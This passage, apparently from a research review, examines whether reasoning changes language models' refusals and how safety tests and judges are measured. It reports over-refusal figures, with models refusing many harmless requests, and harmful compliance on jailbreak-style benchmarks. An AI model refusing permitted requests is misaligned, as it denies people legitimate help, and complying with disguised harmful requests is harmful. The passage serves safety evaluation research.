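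With the phrase, harmful compliance fell by more than over-refusal rose in Qwen3-8B and Olmo. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from 7 to 18 points in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 20 in Olmo. It stayed at 29 points in GPT-OSS-20B and went from 14 to −4 in Phi-4-Reasoning. The wider gaps may reflect some improvement in judgement but don't demonstrate it, because a change of cut-off can widen the gap on its own. Suppose again that a model gives five harmful requests suspicion scores of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and five harmless ones 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. If it starts refusing at 7 instead of 9, it refuses three harmful requests instead of one and still no harmless ones, although its scores haven't changed.

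The traces also show little sign of more careful reasoning. Ri and colleagues counted the switches between refusal and compliance that measurably changed the likely outcome. With the SAFEPATH phrase, the number per trace fell from 0.19 to 0.03 in Olmo and from 0.14 to 0.05 in Phi-4-Reasoning. It fell less in the other two models. The phrase seems to have set the direction of the trace early, after which the model switched less often than usual.

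In Olmo and in Phi-4-Reasoning, the three methods had almost the same effect, which is odd because regular checks leave no text about safety in the trace. Something the methods share might explain part of the change, such as the way the software makes a model continue from a stopped or edited trace. Inserting a neutral phrase of the same length would test this, but Ri and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

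### Teaching a model its safety rules

The claim that reasoning makes models safer owes much to deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. It doesn't depend on a reminder, because training teaches the model both the rules and how to reason about them. There are four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a set of safety-related requests, each with the text of the relevant policy. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
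3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on them. The model now has to produce reasoning that cites the policy without seeing it, so it has to learn the policy's content.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and answers, and a scoring model with access to the policies rewards the good ones.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which example answers were good. The model never saw the rules and had to infer them from many examples. Deliberative alignment also doesn't need people to write reasoning traces or answers, so extending it to new rules takes less work.

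OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing adversarial versions of StrongReject requests and at answering XSTest's harmless questions. None of the inserted phrases in Ri and colleagues' test improved both. But OpenAI compared different models, and XSTest has since become easy even for small models.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi considers the method good at getting a model to follow a content policy, and notes that o1 did somewhat better when it reasoned for longer. That suggests the reasoning contributed something beyond the training. But thezvi points out that the adversarial requests targeted models without this training, so requests aimed at o1's chain of thought might succeed more often. Another objection is that the method only helps a model follow the rules it has, and can't correct badly chosen rules.

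### Copies of the method in open models

Other researchers soon used similar training on open models, but they usually trained a smaller model on example traces written by a different, stronger reasoning model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used several teacher models to train six chat models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, often after such reasoning. Learning from a safer teacher model did not reliably make them safer. Many failures were also due to chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, a model answered safely more than half the time on a significant share of the requests it had failed on a single try.

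Researchers traced the unsafe responses to the original chat model. The trained model's internal state tended to be closer to the original model's at the end of an unsafe response than at the end of a safe one. So they sampled eight responses and kept the one whose internal state differed most from the original model's. This lowered harmful compliance on WildJailbreak by 31% on average, and by 35% in models that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

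This may show that old behaviour survives beneath the new reasoning, as they argue. But the training also changed refusals more than any other kind of response, so the method might just pick refusals, in which case it would pick them for harmless requests too. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%, but neither test contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

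ThinkSafe trains a model on examples it wrote itself, which avoids the mismatch between teacher and student. The researchers tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its trace and answer. They use Llama Guard to remove unsafe responses, delete the added instruction, and train the model on the remaining examples and its normal responses to harmless requests. The method depends on the model already being able to explain what is wrong with a request, even when it would normally comply. It resembles deliberative alignment but does not use written rules.

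The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in the researchers' own test and in Ri and colleagues' test, in per cent.

| Test | Harmful requests, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| *ThinkSafe*, on WildJailbreak and XSTest | 38.4 → 7.4 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| Ri and colleagues, on their hard sets | 86.9 → 30.9 | 6.0 → 44.6 |

Both tests found a large fall in harmful compliance, but they differ on how much refusals of harmless questions rose. The most likely reason is that they used different harmless questions. XSTest's are so easy that even a much more cautious model can answer nearly all of them. Ri and colleagues also trained for one pass through the examples instead of three and adjusted more of the model's weights, so their version was not an exact copy. ThinkSafe helped the other models less. Phi-4-Reasoning's harmful compliance fell only from 47.3% to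 40.8%, while its over-refusal rose from 38.5% to 40.8%.

Adding reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. RAPO, another method in Ri and colleagues' comparison, rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request, and its training includes harmless requests. Its effect on Qwen3-8B was similar to ThinkSafe's, resulting in 34.7% harmful compliance and 35.0% over-refusal. In Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, it raised both rates.

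### Training with and without the reasoning

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the other training. Two experiments come closer to separating them, because the researchers trained the same models on similar examples with and without reasoning before the refusals.

*ThinkSafe* removed the reasoning traces from its example refusals but kept them in the responses to harmless requests. Its combined score averages three harmful response rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. R1-7B scored 43.7 before training, 29.5 after training with the traces and 44.4 after training without them. In that model, the refusals helped only when reasoning came first. R1-8B showed a similar pattern (39.1, 19.1 and 33.7), but Qwen3-0.6B scored slightly better without the traces (27.0) than with them (29.6). *ThinkSafe* suggests that switching between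 reasoning and not reasoning may have disrupted the models. If so, the traces helped partly by keeping the format consistent.

Si and colleagues wanted to reduce mistaken refusals, the opposite of the aim in most of this work. Their method, Think Before Refusal, trains a model to reflect on a safety-related request before refusing it. They trained 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals of harmful requests. They used two versions of the refusals, one with an explanation before each refusal and one without.

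The explanations made the models answer many more harmless questions. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless questions after training without them and 96% after training with explanations written by GPT-4. It complied with none of XSTest's harmful requests in either case, and with 1% of those in MaliciousInstruct. The models' own explanations helped less and sometimes made the models a little less safe. Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful XSTest requests rose from 4% to 7% with its own explanations and to 5% with GPT-4's.

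Reasoning may explain only part of this improvement. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models became too cautious when the safety examples all opened with the same words, even a friendly greeting. Si and colleagues' plain refusals used standard wording, and putting an explanation first moved that wording away from the start of the answer. The model may have refused less because it no longer linked alarming words such as "kill" with a stock apology. The harmful requests were also easy to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would help with disguised ones.

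Even so, these experiments support part of the developers' argument. An inserted phrase can only prompt a model to use what it has already learned to do in its trace, and a model that learned to reason on mathematics may have had little practice in judging requests. Training can provide that practice, and explicit rules give the model something definite to check requests against. OpenAI's results for o1 are consistent with this. So are Anthropic's tests in which thinking improved some Claude models on both measures, although most of the requests were easy to recognise. Ri and colleagues' results don't refute it, because they come from small models and short training runs.

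OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, but on Ri and colleagues' hard requests, thinking led it to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. At least in this model, training to reason about rules seems to have produced reasoning that leads to more refusals, without making the model clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

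## How measurement changes the answer

The experiments on reasoning and refusal used different judges, requests and numbers of samples. Many of the measured effects are only a few percentage points, and choices like these can create, hide or reverse an effect of that size.

### Judges that look for keywords

The simplest way to judge responses is to search them for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as harmful. This method fails on reasoning traces because a model can write that a request is illegal and then fulfil it. In Yang's tests, about 80% of the harmful responses contained a refusal phrase.

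Such a judge can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful responses to 100 requests when it answers directly and 30 when it reasons first. If 1 of the 20 and 24 of the 30 contain a listed phrase, the judge counts 19 harmful responses without reasoning and 6 with it. Reasoning then appears to make the model much safer, although it actually increased the number of harmful responses.

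Jiang and colleagues compared four judges with human labels on responses from six reasoning models. A check for refusal phrases matched the human labels 70.2% of the time, OpenAI's moderation tool 80.5%, a classifier from the HarmBench project 80.9% and Llama Guard 88.2%. The researchers had dropped 88 of the original 360 responses because people found them too unclear to label, so these figures are probably too high.

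Yang labelled 1,440 responses by hand and found that only 60% of the responses the keyword judge labelled harmful really were. This share is the judge's precision. It doesn't reflect how many harmful responses the judge missed, so a judge also needs to be tested for recall, which is the share of all harmful responses that it labels harmful.

The judge's low precision means it labelled many harmless responses harmful, perhaps because those responses changed the subject without refusing. Yang instead blames words such as "illegal" in the traces, but those words should mainly lower recall, since they make harmful responses look like refusals.

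The three language models that Yang tried as judges erred in the opposite direction, finding nearly all the harmful responses but also labelling harmless ones harmful. Their precision varied a lot. Counting a response as harmful only when all three agreed raised precision to almost 100%, though requiring agreement can mean missing more harmful responses than with a single judge.

### Errors that differ between the two modes

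An imperfect judge can still give a fair comparison if it makes the same errors with and without reasoning. Let *p* be the true share of harmful responses, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. The measured rate is then

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *s* and *f* are the same in both modes, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a true rise of 10 points is measured as a rise of 8.5 points, so the judge's errors make the effect look smaller but don't change its direction.

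Now suppose that reasoning has no effect and the true rate is 20% in both modes. Responses with reasoning discuss the crime at more length, so the judge wrongly labels 15% of the harmless ones harmful, compared with 5% of the harmless direct answers. The measured rates are 30% and 22%, an 8-point difference caused entirely by the judge's errors. Jiang and colleagues tested their judges only on reasoning models, so we can't tell from the 88.2% whether Llama Guard makes the same errors on direct answers.

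Two reasonable judges can also give rates of harmful compliance that differ by more than some of the effects being measured. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku to label the same 35,005 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Their labels matched on 89.1% of responses. Llama labeled 5.6% as full compliance, and Claude labeled 8.3%. If partial compliance also counts as harmful, the rates become 13.0% and 19.6%.

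The Claude judge also sometimes labeled identical responses differently. Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response five times for each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets of five.

### Trace, answer or both

Whether the reasoning trace should count depends on the purpose of the test. An unsafe trace matters if users can see it. Users can see R1's traces but, according to Jiang and colleagues, not those of OpenAI's o-series models. To find out whether reasoning changes what a model is willing to answer, though, researchers should judge only the answers. Otherwise, reasoning will look harmful even when the trace is unsafe but the answer is safe, which was common in the DeepSeek experiments.

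Some studies leave it unclear whether the judges saw the model's reasoning trace or only its answer. The instructions for Yang's judges include a sample "answer" that contains a full reasoning trace, so the judges probably saw the traces whenever thinking was on. With a step-by-step prompt, the trace and the answer may be impossible to separate, as they were in the GPT-3 test.

Length limits can cause a similar problem by cutting off a response before the answer begins. This may have happened in Larsen's test, which allowed 512 tokens and used each model's default format. Qwen3-8B, which thinks by default, had the highest refusal rate of the four models, at 92.5%. Ri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens for the reasoning trace alone and found that Qwen3-8B complied with 57.2% of HarmBench requests. HarmBench was also the source of 385 of Larsen's 876 requests. The two studies used different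 judges, but a judge given only the cautious opening of a trace could easily mistake it for a refusal.

### Willing to answer and able to help

A response that doesn't refuse may still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give an example in which a model cheerfully agrees to a harmful request and then only repeats the words of the question. Their StrongReject scoring method gives such a response a low score. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

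(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores 0. A response that doesn't refuse, with ratings of 2 for specific and 4 for convincing, scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the keyword judge scored responses 0.484 too high, and StrongReject's scoring was 0.012 too high. The responses were to adversarial requests worded in various ways, and the keyword judge tended to rank the wordings in the opposite order from people. Wordings that made models refuse less often also tended to make their answers worse, but the keyword judge measured only refusals.

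Keyword matching tends to overestimate harm when a model gives an empty answer, and to underestimate it when a model writes "illegal" in its reasoning trace and then helps with the request.

Reasoning could also make answers more useful without making a model more willing to give them. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests with or without reasoning, but its answers to the other 20 score 0.3 on average without reasoning and 0.6 with it. If refusals score 0, the average over all 100 requests doubles from 0.06 to 0.12, even though the refusal rate is the same. Something like this may have happened with Llama-2-7b, whose harmfulness score rose with a step-by-step prompt although fewer of its answers counted as harmful.

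A test of willingness should therefore report the refusal rate separately from the quality of the answers. Souly and colleagues measured quality alone by using a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse, so any change in its score reflected ability. Running this kind of model with and without reasoning would show how much reasoning adds to the quality of the answers.

### One response per request

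Because a model's output is partly random, a single response may not be typical. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion weights and sampled 20 responses to each, five at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had responses with more than one kind of label. Many of these differences were small, and counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average from 24.9% of requests to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text received by far the least consistent responses.

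For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority of the 20 responses for 92.5% of requests, and three responses matched it for about 95%. When the temperature was fixed, one response matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Testing at temperature 0 shows only the response a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, but most people use models at higher temperatures. It also doesn't guarantee identical responses. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. These differences have more chances to grow in a long reasoning trace.

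With enough requests, one response to each can still give a good estimate of the overall rate, because random variation mostly averages out. But it does not reliably show which requests reasoning affects. If a model fulfils a request half the time both with and without reasoning, a single response with reasoning and a single response without it will differ half the time by chance. Some of the GPT-3 answers that Shaikh and colleagues read because they had "switched" to harmful may have switched by chance.

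Testing only one response per request also understates the risk from a user who asks repeatedly. When Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses from the full R1 to each of 60 plain requests, 93.7% of the responses were safe, but all five were safe for only 78.3% of the requests.

### Comparing request by request

Most of the on/off experiments use the same requests in both modes, but many report only an average for each mode. This wastes information, because much of the uncertainty in an average comes from how easy or hard the requests happen to be, which is the same in both modes.

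Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 requests without reasoning and 340 with it. If these were two separate groups of requests, the 4-point rise would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points (at 95% confidence), so it could be chance. Now suppose we know that 70 requests changed from harmless to harmful and 30 changed the other way. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *n* is the number of requests, the margin is about

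1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

which is 1.9 points. The rise is the same but is now very unlikely to be chance.

Researchers who collect several responses per request can compare the two refusal rates for each request and average the differences, as Ri and colleagues did. But extra responses don't make up for having too few requests. Souly and colleagues calculate that their full set of 313 requests can estimate an average score only to within about 4.6 points out of 100 in the worst case, at 90% confidence.

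### Four results on one scale

Percentage points are a poor way to compare effects that start from very different rates. A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time can improve by at most half a point. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of a harmful answer are the harmful share divided by the harmless share:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

GPT-3's text-davinci-003 gave harmful answers 22% of the time without the step-by-step prompt and 75% of the time with it. The prompt raised the odds of a harmful answer from 0.282 (0.22 / 0.78) to 3 (0.75 / 0.25), a factor of about 10.6. A factor of 1 would mean no change, and a factor below 1 would mean that harmful answers became less likely.

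| Model | Requests | Judge | Harmful without reasoning | Harmful with reasoning | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Plain | The researchers | 22% | 75% | +53 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Adversarial | Llama Guard 3 | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harder, reworded | Anthropic's automatic judge | 0.95% | 1.81% | +0.86 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | Anthropic's automatic judge | 0.47% | 0.26% | −0.21 | 0.55 |

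The figures come from Shaikh and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Anthropic. The rise for Qwen3-32B is about twelve times the rise for Haiku 4.5 in percentage points, but Haiku's rise is slightly larger in odds. The better scale depends on the question. For a company that answers millions of requests, the number of extra harmful answers depends on the change in percentage points. The change in odds better measures how strongly reasoning affected each model.

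The table shows the direction of each effect more reliably than its size, because the rows use different requests and judges. The GPT-3 row also tests a phrase at the start of the answer, while the others test turning thinking on or off. The choice of requests alone can change a rate greatly, as it did for Qwen3-8B between AdvBench and the hard sets.

Averaging over easy and hard requests also makes the change in odds look smaller. Suppose reasoning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 4 for every request. If half the requests start with a 1% chance of a harmful answer and half with a 50% chance, reasoning raises those chances to 3.9% and 80%. The average rises from 25.5% to 41.9%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.1. Two models could therefore respond equally strongly to reasoning and still get different figures in such a table.

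Whether reasoning makes harmful responses more or less likely can even depend on which requests are tested. On Anthropic's standard test, which wasn't limited to English, reasoning lowered Haiku 4.5's odds of a harmful response by about 33%.

### Designing a sound test

A test of whether reasoning changes a model's willingness to give harmful content would need to do the following:

1. Run one model in both modes with the same weights, temperature and other instructions. Use a thinking switch if the model has one, and allow enough length for nearly every trace to finish.
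2. Use the same requests in both modes, in the same neutral words. If the model needs an instruction to reason, the wording shouldn't mention safety or assume that the model will help. The other condition should have an irrelevant instruction of similar length in the same place.
3. Include plain and adversarial harmful requests, along with harmless requests that share their subjects and alarming words. Some of each must be hard enough for the model to get wrong.
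4. Sample several responses to each request in each mode, and compare the modes request by request.
5. Show the judge only the request and the final answer, without saying which mode produced it. People should label a sample from each mode to check whether the judge's errors are similar in both.
6. Record refusals separately from how specific and useful the other answers are.

Ri and colleagues come closest. They sampled repeatedly, judged only the final answers, included harmless requests, and set the length limit high enough that fewer than 1% of reasoning traces reached it. But reasoning can't be turned on or off in three of their four models, and their classifiers recorded whether a model refused, not how much its answer would help someone. They could fix the second problem without running the models again by scoring how useful the answers they already collected are.
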